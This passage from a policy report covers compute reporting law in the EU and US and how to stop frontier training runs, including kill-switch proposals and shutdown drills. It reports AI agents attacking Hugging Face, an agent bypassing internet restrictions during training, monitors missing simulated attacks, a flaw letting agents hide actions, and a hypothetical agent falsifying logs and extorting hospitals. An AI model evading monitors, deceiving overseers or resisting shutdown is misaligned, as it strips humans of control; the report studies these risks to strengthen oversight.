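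Counting chip-hours should be allowed, since the provider is measuring its own machines and a large training run is not illegal. A duty to scan all customers' files for dangerous training code would very probably violate the ban on general monitoring. It is less clear whether the ban covers classifying jobs from chip telemetry, which doesn't require reading stored files but could mean watching every customer continuously for one kind of activity. A duty that began only after a customer passed a chip-hour threshold would look much less like general monitoring. The EU could also write an exception into a later regulation, which a member state could not do on its own.

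The act does require hosting providers to tell the police promptly if they become aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. A provider that learned of such a threat from a training run would already have to report it, whatever the run's size.

Neither the Digital Services Act nor the Data Act is part of UK law.

### Changes under negotiation in late 2026

The EU is considering amending several of these laws through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the position keeps the definition of personal data and adds standards for pseudonyms. Lewis Silkin reports that the new provision, Article 25a, reflects the Court's ruling on coded data.

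Critics see a larger change. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, which draws on the privacy group noyb, warns that IP addresses and user IDs would regularly fall outside the GDPR. These accounts can be reconciled, because a new article can narrow the definition's effect without changing its wording. Even on the critics' reading, the change would help a custodian that receives only codes more than a provider that knows its customers' names.

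The Council also wants stronger safeguards against trade secrets leaking outside the EU when companies share data, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. None of this is law yet. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament agrees its own position.

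### American records and the Stored Communications Act

In the United States, the most important statute is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It covers companies that offer the public computer storage or processing over a network, which probably includes cloud providers that rent out AI accelerators but not landlords that supply only space and power. The act treats the contents of customers' communications and files differently from records about customers, but a provider may not voluntarily give either to American authorities unless an exception applies.

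| Information | What the authorities normally need to compel disclosure |
|---|---|
| Contents | A search warrant |
| Name, address, login times, IP addresses, source of payment | A subpoena |
| Other customer records, probably including detailed chip-hours | A court order based on specific facts showing relevance to a criminal investigation |

The emergency exception allows, but does not require, a provider to disclose contents or records if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. Passing 10^26 operations would not in itself be an emergency, but evidence that AI agents were attacking a hospital's systems might be. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face did not obviously threaten anyone with injury. A provider in that position might instead use the exception for protecting its own rights or property, if the attack also endangered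 the provider's own systems.

These exceptions leave little room for routine reports to a regulator. An agency such as the Commerce Department probably could not create a new exception by regulation, although Congress could by statute. Providers could also use the exception for customer consent by requiring customers to agree to such reports before renting a very large cluster.

The ban on volunteering records applies only to disclosure to federal, state and local authorities in the United States. Under this act, an American provider may therefore tell the European Commission how many chip-hours a customer used, but may not volunteer the same figure to the Commerce Department. The provider may also give the records, though not the contents, to a private custodian.

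The act already lets the authorities require a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days, renewable for another 90, while they seek a subpoena, order or warrant.

### Lu's constitutional argument

Congress could amend the act, but the Constitution would still apply. Lu (2025) argues in *Compute Monitoring* that reports of objective usage data are probably constitutional, but that forcing providers to open encrypted customer data probably is not.

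Her strongest example is confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps data encrypted or isolated even while processing it. The provider runs the machines but cannot read the customer's code or data, so a law requiring it to check whether a model was dangerous might force it to build a way to read them.

Lu first considers the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches by the government. It does not restrict a private company acting for its own reasons, so the provider's reason for searching matters a great deal. Her closest comparison is to online companies that search for images of child sexual abuse. Several appeals courts have held that companies doing this voluntarily are not government agents, even though federal law requires them to report what they find. A provider that reported only training runs it already knew about would be in a similar position. But if a new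 law made it search customer data it had never inspected before, it would struggle to show that it had its own business reason for the search.

The next question is whether the customer can reasonably expect privacy. Lu compares encryption to locking a briefcase, but the legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption cannot create such an expectation, partly because decoding a text resembles translating a foreign language. Lu and other critics reply that an encryption key excludes outsiders as a lock does, and that nobody can work out the key from general knowledge.

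A contract might weaken the customer's claim to privacy, but courts disagree about how much. Some have treated acceptance of a provider's terms as consent to a search, while others have found that vague terms leave the expectation of privacy intact. A clause meant to secure consent should therefore state plainly what the provider will measure and who will receive the data.

Even if a provider searches a customer's data lawfully, the government may not be allowed to search further. If software flags a file and no employee opens it, some appeals courts require the police to get a warrant before opening it, and others do not. A regulator that received an automated alert about a training run could be similarly unsure whether it needs a warrant before inspecting the underlying data.

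Lu's other argument rests on the First Amendment, which protects people from being forced to speak as well as from censorship. Courts generally allow the government to require businesses to disclose "purely factual" and uncontroversial information if this is not too burdensome. Chip-hours and dates should qualify, but a duty to report whether a model could assist cyberattacks would face stricter review because that is a judgement.

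She also argues that forcing a provider to write decryption software would be compelled speech, because courts have recognised some computer code as expression and the software would contradict the provider's public promises of privacy. This argument is less certain than her point about opinions. Other scholars argue that purely functional code is not protected, and the main test case, Apple's refusal in 2016 to help the FBI unlock an iPhone, ended without a ruling because the FBI got into the phone another way. A law could avoid the question by requiring developers of very large models, rather than providers, to grant access to inspectors.

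The Fourth Amendment argument is limited because a search without a warrant can still be reasonable. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court upheld compulsory drug and alcohol tests for railway staff after accidents, which private railways carried out for the government. Courts might also uphold safety inspections of frontier training if they were narrow enough.

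### Usage data after *Chatrie*

Lu's view that chip-hours receive little constitutional protection rests on the third-party doctrine, under which people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. In June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court narrowed that doctrine in *Chatrie v. United States*, holding that police had conducted a search when they obtained a phone's location history from Google. The official summary contrasts location data with telephone numbers and bank records, and compares it to emails and documents that users regard as their own even on Google's servers.

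In *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, Laperruque and Ringrose (2026) derive two questions from the decision: how sensitive the data are, and whether the customer shared them so that the company could use them. Chip-hours still look unprotected on this test, because they reveal little about anyone's private life and the provider needs them for billing. Customer content looks better protected than when Lu wrote, possibly even if it is unencrypted.

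The law is less clear on detailed telemetry. Providers measure their own hardware, but the measurements can be used to infer what customers are doing, and customers don't rent chips for that purpose. In 2018, a federal appeals court held that a city's recording of household electricity use every 15 minutes was a search, but a reasonable one. The expectation of privacy is lower in a data centre than in a home, but National Law Review's *Supreme Court Ruling Creates New Opportunities to Challenge Government Data Requests* predicts that both businesses and individuals will use *Chatrie* to challenge broad demands for digital records.

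Providers have rights in their own records too. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show police their guest registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. A duty to give logs to a regulator on request should therefore include a quick way to challenge the request.

### Trade secrets

The size and timing of a training run can be valuable to a competitor even when they are not personal data. Someone who knew that a developer had started using 38,000 chips in March could estimate the run's cost and perhaps when the model would be released. If the developer's shares were publicly traded, that information might also affect their price. According to Allison and Triolo, French AI experts warned President Macron that the American proposal raised privacy and trade-secret concerns and could reinforce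 American dominance.

Trade-secret law protects information that has commercial value because it is secret, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. It does not generally prevent a legislature from requiring companies to disclose such information confidentially to a public authority, and the EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 expressly preserves such requirements. The more serious risk is that the authority later releases the information. In the United States, people can request records from federal agencies, but an exemption covers confidential business information, and officials who disclose trade secrets unlawfully can face prosecution. A company may also be entitled to compensation if an agency promises confidentiality and then publishes its trade secrets.

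None of this prevents a leak or careless handling by a recipient. A regulator should therefore collect less detail than the law allows, and should not let staff at a competing cloud company see the reports.

### One report under two legal systems

Suppose a French developer rents 30,000 H100s in Ireland from an American provider for 100 days. The provider writes a report naming the developer and recording its use of 3 million chip-days between 1 March and 8 June, enough for a run of about 10^26 operations.

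The GDPR hardly matters if the report goes to the European Commission, because the report contains no personal data. Adding the account manager's name and IP address would make the GDPR apply without improving the estimate. The AI Act requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the 10^25 threshold, but does not require the cloud provider to do the same. The provider would therefore need permission in its contract or the developer's consent to report. A new statute would give it a firm basis for reporting, and the Commission could then compare its report with the developer's notification.

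If the report goes to the US Commerce Department, the Stored Communications Act probably forbids the provider from disclosing it voluntarily. The developer's consent would remove that obstacle and most of the trade-secret conflict under the Data Act. Consent would not settle the GDPR question if the Department also asked for the names of the developer's owners, as the 2024 draft would have required for foreign customers.

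If the developer and the chips were both in Virginia, European law would generally not apply, but the Department would still struggle to get the figure from the provider. A subpoena would cover the customer's name and payment details. An order for detailed chip-hours requires a criminal investigation, and training a large model is not a crime. Unless the Department could use national-security powers, it would need the customer's consent or a new statute, or would have to ask the developer directly.

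The wording also matters. "Used 3 million chip-days" is a fact from the billing system, while "trained a 10^26-operation model" is an inference that may be wrong. "Trained a potentially dangerous model" is an opinion. Of the three, it would be the hardest to defend under Lu's First Amendment analysis and would harm the customer most if it were mistaken.

### Designs that reduce the conflict

The simplest safeguard is to report only that a named company has passed a threshold, perhaps with the calendar quarter but without exact dates or chip numbers. The regulator could ask for more if the developer had not filed a matching notice. Allison and Triolo suggest a similar arrangement between countries. Developers would report to their own governments, which would share selected information under agreed rules, and American cloud companies would confirm only that the notice existed. The US government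 would then not routinely receive details of French or Japanese training runs.

If customer content ever has to be opened, requiring several independent grounds for suspicion would limit the intrusion. Goemans and colleagues consider inspecting selected logs only when an automated classifier finds signs of dangerous content, computing use also surges, and the customer's verified business does not explain it. Lu suggests chip firmware that would report only compliance, but this is still at the research stage.

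Lu acknowledges that a regulator can do less with less information. If providers report only training runs above a threshold, they would miss a run split among five providers. Catching it requires the much lower threshold that Seferis and Fist suggest, which means providers would also report many more innocent companies.

An independent custodian could ease this conflict by adding up the reported compute in place of a public body. It would know each customer only by a code and would alert the regulator only when the total for a code passed 10^26 operations. The regulator would then ask the providers for the customer's name. In the United States, the custodian would have to be genuinely private, because courts might treat a body acting on the government's behalf as part of the government.

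All five providers would have to produce the same code for the same customer. They could each hash the customer's company registration number, but the custodian could then identify the customer by hashing every number in the public register and looking for a match. The providers would therefore need to add a shared secret key to the number before hashing it, and keep that key from the custodian.

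## How would a training run be stopped in practice?

A regulator that learns which customer is behind a suspicious run may want the run stopped while it investigates. Several companies can stop it, from the developer to the electricity utility. The choice of company affects how fast the run stops, who else loses service and how easily the developer can start again.

### From a command to a circuit breaker

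Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper, describe a ladder of six responses to an AI system that has escaped human control:

1. The developer, or the company using the model, detects the problem.
2. The developer or cloud provider voluntarily disconnects the system from the network or revokes its credentials, such as passwords and access keys.
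3. The developer shuts down the model.
4. The data-centre operator shuts down the facility.
5. The authorities compel network companies to cut the connections.
6. The utility, the grid operator or the government cuts the electricity.

Cutting power comes last because it is the least precise and most costly response. The paper concerns models in use, which need far less computing than training and can run at many small sites, so a frontier training run is easier to find. The best order also differs slightly for training, where ending the job should come before cutting the network because ending the job affects no other customer.

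The table applies the ladder to a training run. The speeds are rough estimates for companies that have prepared, not measurements.

| Stopping point | Who acts | Likely speed after the decision | Effect on other customers | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the job (rung 3) | Developer | Seconds, or a few minutes if it saves a checkpoint first | None | All checkpoints, and machines ready to restart |
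| Suspend the account or its machines (closest to rung 2) | Cloud provider | Minutes | Usually none, unless the account belongs to a reseller | Stored checkpoints, if the provider preserves them |
| Cut the network (rungs 2 and 5) | Cloud provider, operator or internet companies | Minutes within one company, hours or more across several | Everyone who shares the connection | Checkpoints, and possibly a job that is still running |
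| Power down a hall (rung 4) | Data-centre operator | Minutes, or longer for an orderly shutdown | Every tenant in the hall | Stored checkpoints, but not the contents of the chips' memory |
| Open the grid connection (rung 6) | Utility or grid operator | Minutes to disconnect, but hours or days before the computers stop | Every tenant on the site, and perhaps other grid users | Everything, until backup power runs out |

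None of these steps stops copies of the model that are already running elsewhere.

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) states that "there's no single plug to pull". According to DW, the "kill switch" that some members of the US Congress want to require would involve the AI company disabling or throttling a number of technical processes rather than flipping a physical switch.

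The developer can stop a training run most precisely because it knows which job to end. Its engineers tell the scheduler, the software that assigns chips to jobs, to save a checkpoint and end the run. Other jobs on the same cluster can continue.

To stop a training run, a cloud provider must stop the machines as well as revoke the customer's access keys, because revoking the keys prevents new commands but does not end programs that are already running. If the customer rents bare machines, the provider may have no login to the operating system, but it can usually still switch each server off through a management controller, a small separate computer built into the server.

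Training cannot continue without the internal network between the chips, but the chips may not stop immediately if it is cut. *FFTrainer* (2025), a paper on faster recovery from faults, notes that Nvidia's communication software waits ten minutes by default before it treats an unresponsive connection as a failure.

The external connection links the cluster to the internet. Cutting it isolates any AI agents in the run and prevents anyone from copying the model out, but training can continue if the data is already on site. Speed matters here because weights are quick to copy. *SPARe* (2026), a simulation study of training on more than 100,000 chips, assumes a model with 10 trillion weights that take up 20 terabytes. Over a connection of 100 gigabits per second:

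20 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10^11 bits per second = 1,600 seconds ≈ 27 minutes

A full checkpoint is several times larger than the weights because it also includes the numbers needed to resume training, but the weights alone are enough to run the model. Stopping the copying also requires closing every route. Colgan and colleagues warn that this may involve many private companies, and that missing a single route is a problem.

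To power down a hall, the operator has to open the circuit breakers between the backup batteries and the servers. If it opens the breakers on the other side of the batteries, the batteries will keep the servers running. It should keep the cooling on while the equipment is hot, and leave the storage and log servers running if they have a separate supply.

### Large runs stop every few hours anyway

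A sudden stop does not ruin a training run. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) recounts that when Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and that hardware caused 78 percent of them. Meta still spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training because its software recovered automatically.

More recent systems recover better. The same paper reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was doing useful training 97 percent of the time over three months with 9,600 chips. Its software detected 38,236 explicit failures in that time. If each had stopped the whole run, the remaining 3 percent would have allowed only about six seconds per stop on average, so most must have had smaller effects.

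Larger clusters fail more often because they have more parts. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between chips, cites an estimate for a cluster of 100,000. Even if each chip's network link lasted five years on average, the first failure would probably come within half an hour:

5 years ≈ 43,800 hours

43,800 hours ÷ 100,000 links ≈ 0.44 hours, or 26 minutes

The same calculation for 30,000 chips gives about an hour and a half. Microsoft has reported a failure every 45 minutes, according to *Mycroft* (2025), another paper on training reliability.

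Restarting takes longer than stopping. The software has to detect the fault, re-establish communication among the chips and then load the checkpoint. *FFTrainer* cites a case in which setting up communication among 2,048 chips took 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. Loading the checkpoint took tens of seconds but could not begin until the network was ready.

Automatic recovery can undo an emergency stop, because the scheduler may treat the stop as a fault and restart the job. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyses a Korean cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 chips that trained a language model between August and December 2025. The cluster made 73 automatic restart attempts in 12 series, with a median interval of 11 minutes between attempts. A third of the series ended with the job running again, 2.7 times the success rate of manual recovery. Whoever stops a run in an emergency also has to switch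 off automatic restarts or take the machines away from the job.

### What a stop costs

Consider a run on 30,000 chips that saves a checkpoint every half hour. If someone cuts it off without warning just before the next save, the developer loses half an hour of work. If the cluster then stands idle, it loses much more:

lost work: 30,000 chips × 0.5 hours = 15,000 chip-hours

one idle day: 30,000 chips × 24 hours = 720,000 chip-hours

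At the illustrative rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the lost work is worth at most $30,000, and $15,000 on average, while an idle day costs $1.44 million. Actual prices depend on the chip and the contract, but at any price an idle day costs 48 times as much as the largest loss of work. The whole 96-day run would cost about $138 million, so a day's delay adds about 1 percent.

Half-hourly checkpoints are a realistic assumption. *MoFa* (2025), a paper that models the performance of training runs, treats the total time as the sum of four parts:

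total time = useful training + initial start-up + recovery from failures + saving checkpoints

Frequent saves reduce the work lost at each failure but take time themselves. *SPARe* assumes one minute per save. If the chips had to wait, 48 saves a day would use up 24,000 chip-hours, more than the work lost in one sudden stop. Engineers have a rule of thumb for the best interval, which is roughly the square root of twice the save time multiplied by the average time between failures. With one-minute saves and a failure every three hours:

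√(2 × 1 minute × 180 minutes) ≈ 19 minutes

A large site loses money faster than this example suggests. Thirty thousand chips at $2 an hour each cost $1,000 a minute. In *AI data centres' volatile power demand strains equipment, threatens grids*, Malik reports estimates of lost revenue ranging from thousands to hundreds of thousands of dollars a minute, depending on the facility and its work.

A short precautionary stop costs little compared with a long delay in deciding when the run can resume. Suppose staff pause the run after an alert, find within 30 minutes that it was false, and take another 30 minutes to restart. The pause wastes 30,000 chip-hours, or $60,000, plus at most $30,000 of lost work. If the decision to resume took two weeks, the idle chips would cost about $20 million, before counting the commercial harm of releasing the model late.

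### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

OpenAI has had to make that decision twice. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for work that could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how staff restored a more limited way to execute code, then checked each workload before allowing it to resume.

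OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued while the largest planned run stayed on hold, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August while still holding back some smaller experiments, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

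A data-centre landlord could not have been so selective. But OpenAI had time to plan these pauses and set the terms itself, so they are poor evidence of how well it would have carried out an urgent order from someone else.

In August, OpenAI described a stricter emergency procedure. Its monitoring system should issue an alert within 30 minutes of identifying worrying activity. If the alert is of the highest priority, the safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed for the inference it covers.

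On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions. The monitoring raised an alert, but the run did not stop automatically as expected, and staff were confused about whether it should have been stopped. They stopped it manually about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). If the August rule for the most serious alerts applied, they took about five times as long as it allows.

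Ending a job takes seconds, so nearly all of the delay was organisational. OpenAI decided not to resume training that model. It also paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any inference that let them use tools. Training resumed on 1 October after a security overhaul, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

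OpenAI now wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", Axios reports. These would remove the uncertainty about who should act, but false alarms would waste more computing time. A detector that wrongly stopped a run three times a day, for half an hour each time, would waste about 6 percent of the cluster's time, not counting restarts.

An automatic stop also fails if the monitoring misses the danger. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials of each. According to Axios, half of the attacks went undetected in all ten trials, and only eight were caught every time. METR and Redwood Research found a flaw at OpenAI that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified this.

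### Why cutting grid power is a weak tool

Colgan and colleagues call disconnection from the grid "at best a weak backstop", partly because data centres have their own power. When the grid connection fails, batteries take over at once while the generators start. The generators can run as long as they have fuel, often a day or more. The Brown paper refers to two recent events in which data centres kept running this way after losing their grid connection.

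The US government relies on data centres' ability to run on backup power. In July 2026, the Energy Department told East Coast data centres to use their backup generators during a heatwave to leave more grid power for residents' air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). Some sites also generate part of their normal supply. Malik mentions gas turbines at SpaceX's Colossus site in Memphis.

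Disconnecting a data centre from the grid would stop a training run only if the operator also kept the batteries and generators off. An operator willing to do that could instead power down the hall used for the run. Disconnection is useful mainly against an operator that refuses or cannot be reached, but such an operator may also leave its generators running.

Suddenly losing a very large customer can also disturb the grid. Power stations must match demand from second to second, so when demand drops they produce too much, and voltage and frequency rise until other equipment adjusts. If either rises too far, protective systems may disconnect power stations or lines, which can spread the disturbance.

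When a transmission line fault led dozens of data centres in Northern Virginia to switch to backup power together, the grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, according to IBTimes UK's *'Over-Revving the Engine'*. The computers kept running, but grid operators had to act quickly to stabilise the system.

A single run may be too small to cause such trouble. The 30,000 H100s in the earlier example draw 21 megawatts, or perhaps twice that with cooling and other equipment. Even the higher figure is less than 3 percent of the load lost in Virginia. The risk is much greater at a campus of a gigawatt or more. Malik reports that a gigawatt site uses as much power as a city the size of Boston, and that half that load can switch on and off every few seconds.

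The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, has found that about three quarters of the data-centre load models it examined do not adequately represent these rapid changes. Grid operators may therefore be unable to predict how a sudden disconnection would affect the grid. Earlier in 2026, NERC issued a rare level-three alert that required large data centres to address the immediate risks and respond by 3 August.

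Even ending a job by command can cause a sharp drop in power use, because all the chips go idle together. Some operators already run meaningless calculations on their chips to smooth out power use. In an emergency, they could end the training job at once and then reduce these calculations over several minutes. This would waste some electricity but give the grid time to adjust.

### Chips that stop without a new licence

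*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that combines legal limits and registers of chips with hardware controls built into the chips. These controls include caps on the number of operations a chip may perform and "offline licensing".

A licensed chip would use up an allowance, perhaps measured in operations, as it worked, and would stop if the allowance ran out. An authority would renew the allowance by issuing a digitally signed message, whose signature the chip would check with a key fixed in its circuits. The chip would not need a permanent internet connection.

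Ansari describes two ways to protect such a control from tampering. Designers could scatter thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each able to disable essential circuits. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors would take up only 0.5 percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. An owner would have to defeat many blocks, but each would be physically exposed. Alternatively, a separate guard processor in a sealed enclosure could control everything that enters or leaves the chip. It would be easier to protect but would be a single point of failure. Nobody has published how much it would slow the chip.

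The length of the licence determines how useful it is in an emergency. At the speed assumed earlier, an H100 performs about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day. If an authority had just issued a month's allowance to 30,000 chips, they could still perform:

30,000 chips × 30 days × 3.5 × 10^19 ≈ 3 × 10^25 operations

That is almost a third of a 10^26-operation run. A one-day licence would stop the run within 24 hours, but if the licensing service failed for more than a day, every other licensed chip would stop too. A remote command that acted immediately would need a live connection, which somebody could block or attack.

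Attackers could also exploit a licensing system. Anyone who stole the authority's signing key could authorise forbidden work indefinitely, and an attacker who disrupted renewals could shut down ordinary services. Dividing the key among several institutions would reduce the risk of theft but slow renewals. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), which attacks the bill in Congress, makes a more extreme claim in its title, that mandatory switches would cause the disaster they are meant to prevent.

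The hardware controls are also years from being ready to deploy. Axios reports that CNAS, which in 2024 proposed chips with operating licences, says versions of the technology already exist but would need hardening against sophisticated attacks. Ansari finds no working prototypes of secure metering. The development estimate he cites implies that chips from a programme begun in 2027 would become common between mid-2032 and 2035. Al Ramiah and colleagues also accept that the controls are not ready.

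A commercial cloud provider can stop its own machines in minutes, so licensed chips would add little to its emergency powers. They would be more useful where the chips' owner refuses to cooperate, or where governments want a lasting limit on training. Even then, the owner could continue training from a checkpoint on older chips that lack the licensing control.

### What an operator should rehearse

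An emergency drill should test the people and the records as well as the switches. A cloud provider and a developer could practise the following sequence together:

1. Staff receive a simulated alert or order and confirm that it is genuine by calling a number they agreed on beforehand.
2. The provider identifies every machine that the run uses, including storage and machines at linked sites.
3. The developer saves a checkpoint, ends the job and switches off automatic restarts.
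4. In a second version, the developer does not answer, and the provider stops the machines through management accounts that neither the customer nor its AI agents can reach.
5. The provider closes the external connections and checks the traffic meters for any path it missed.
6. Staff make the logs and checkpoints read-only, so that nobody can alter them or resume training from them on another account.
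7. The data-centre operator powers down one hall in stages, tells the grid operator what to expect and makes sure the backup power does not restart the servers.
8. A named person decides what evidence is needed to resume, and the developer restarts the run from the checkpoint.

An observer should record how long each step takes and where people hesitate. OpenAI's September incident suggests that the team needs a default response. If nobody can show by a fixed time that a serious alert is false, the person on duty should stop the run without waiting for a meeting.

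Some drills should include false information. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable AI system might falsify the monitoring data or deceive the people who would order a shutdown. The organisers could therefore give the team a dashboard showing that the run has stopped, while an independent power or network meter shows it is still active. The team should also practise without its normal chat system and passwords, since an intruder might control both.

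Staff can practise most of a shutdown without interrupting useful work. A large run breaks down every few hours, so they can delay a restart by ten minutes and rehearse on the idle cluster. On 30,000 chips, that delay uses 5,000 chip-hours, or $10,000 at $2 per chip-hour. The operator can practise powering down a data hall before the first tenant moves in, and again during scheduled maintenance.

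## Who may order a run to be stopped, and with what protection against error?

Someone must have the legal power to order a shutdown, even if staff have rehearsed how to confirm that an order is genuine. As of December 2026, none of the UK, the United States and the EU appears to have a law written for stopping a frontier training run. Most of the powers that exist, or that legislators have proposed, apply to released models or buildings and affect a run only indirectly.

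### Alex Sobel's clause

The most detailed text is UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, a clause that Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed. Eleven other MPs supported it, including Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru members.

Under the clause, ministers could make regulations giving the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system. The Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe that:

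1. something had compromised the security or operation of an important computer network;
2. an AI system "used or deployed by a data centre" had caused the problem or contributed to it;
3. the problem posed a catastrophic risk, meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

The regulations would also require data-centre operators to install the equipment needed to carry out an order, keep a secure communication channel for the Secretary of State, and hold regular emergency exercises. Before resuming after a shutdown, an operator would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another. Failing to meet these requirements would be a criminal offence.

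The clause counts an AI system as "used or deployed" only if it is available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to operators of essential services. A model still in training would not normally qualify, so a minister could not directly order its training run to stop. The minister could stop the run only indirectly, by closing the whole data centre if a released system there caused an emergency.

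According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group Control AI, argued that the clause would also help if the government had reason to believe that someone was developing superintelligent AI in Britain. The definition supports that reading only if a released system has already caused an emergency. It might not even cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, if the agents responsible ran on a model that only its developer could use.

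The equipment and exercise requirements are an exception, because they do apply to data centres used for training. If a minister reasonably believed that an operator had broken them, or might be about to, the regulations could allow the minister to close the premises or turn off systems. On a literal reading, the government could therefore close a training site for lacking the right communication channel, without first showing a catastrophic risk. The drafters probably did not intend this, but a court would start with the literal wording.

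The protections against error are uneven too. If the government closed an operator's premises under these enforcement powers, the operator would receive written reasons and could apply to the High Court, which could cancel the measure or order compensation. The clause requires the government to give this notice only as soon as practicable after a shutdown, although Computer Weekly reported that operators would get as much notice as possible beforehand. The clause provides neither notice nor a special right to go to court for the main power, the emergency direction. The operator would have to seek judicial review, the ordinary way of challenging a government decision, which seldom leads to damages.

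Parliament would learn of a direction within seven days, and ministers would have to try to arrange a debate in both Houses. The clause does not limit how long a shutdown could last or protect compliant operators from lawsuits by their customers.

### What the British government offered instead

MPs debated the clause on 16 June 2026. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, later proposed a similar power in the House of Lords, which suggests that the clause did not pass. He called the power a "vital safety net" for halting a runaway system before it could damage critical infrastructure, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reports that Control AI backed both men's efforts.

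The government resisted, replying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", according to Mondaq. This is a strong point about released models, because a minister who closed a data centre in London would not affect a model running in Virginia. British companies would also still depend on foreign technology, according to ITPro. The reply is weaker for a training run in Britain, which occupies a known building and cannot easily continue elsewhere. But such runs may be rare, because the UK has no general-purpose model developer of its own, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece by Smith (2026) for UnHerd.

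On 12 October the government said it would explore strengthening the bill against AI-related risks to hospitals, utilities and other essential services. HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre and the government's AI Security Institute were also working out how to respond to incidents involving autonomous agents. A week later the government tabled its own amendment. According to Telecompaper, the amendment's stated aim is to help the government understand how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and stop them from recurring, and detailed regulations and an industry consultation will follow.

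Smith reads the amendment much more broadly. In her account, ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to test their own models, and penalise those that refused. A developer could come within the bill's scope as a "critical supplier" if an energy company or data centre used its model. This would give ministers power over models already in use. Neither account mentions stopping a training run, although the later regulations could go further.

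Part 4 of the bill would let the Secretary of State give directions to regulated companies, including large data centres, for national-security purposes. According to Mondaq, these directions would override other legal requirements. The Secretary of State might therefore direct an operator to isolate a tenant whose training run threatened national security. But the power seems designed for threats to the regulated company's own systems, such as hostile equipment in its network, so a developer could argue that it does not cover a dangerous model.

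The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 also gives ministers a general power to make emergency regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the need is urgent and existing law may not be enough. In principle, such regulations could stop a run, but the government would need evidence that an emergency had begun or was about to begin. It did not use this power even during the Covid-19 pandemic.

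In late October 2026 the bill was at report stage in the Lords, peers' last substantial chance to change it. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* counts 64 government amendments at that point, and three from Lord Tarassenko on statutory powers for the AI Security Institute. The Commons would have to agree to any changes before the bill became law.

### American officials and the courts

Colgan and colleagues' main legal finding is that US federal and state authorities have no quick, lawful way to cut power to an AI system that they decide has escaped its operator's control. They expect that the authorities would realistically have to go to court if the companies did not act voluntarily.

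Colgan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a mid-sized firm that builds an agent for commercial hacking work on a licensed model and runs it in rented data-centre space. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and starts to extract payments disguised as consulting fees. The model's original developer has no control over the agent, and the firm sees nothing wrong because the agent has falsified its logs. If the data-centre operator refused to act, a court could order it to, but this would take time. Colgan and colleagues consider the existing legal authorities for ordering internet companies to cut the connections ill-suited, untested or both.

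A court has some advantages over an official whose legal authority is uncertain. It can give a named company an order and punish disobedience as contempt, and it needs no new statute if the conduct is already illegal. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side if specific facts clearly show that immediate and irreparable injury would otherwise follow. The order normally lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same length of time.

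In 2011 the US Justice Department used this procedure against Coreflood, a network of hijacked computers that stole financial information. A temporary restraining order against the people behind it allowed the authorities to replace the network's control servers and send infected machines a command that stopped the malicious program.

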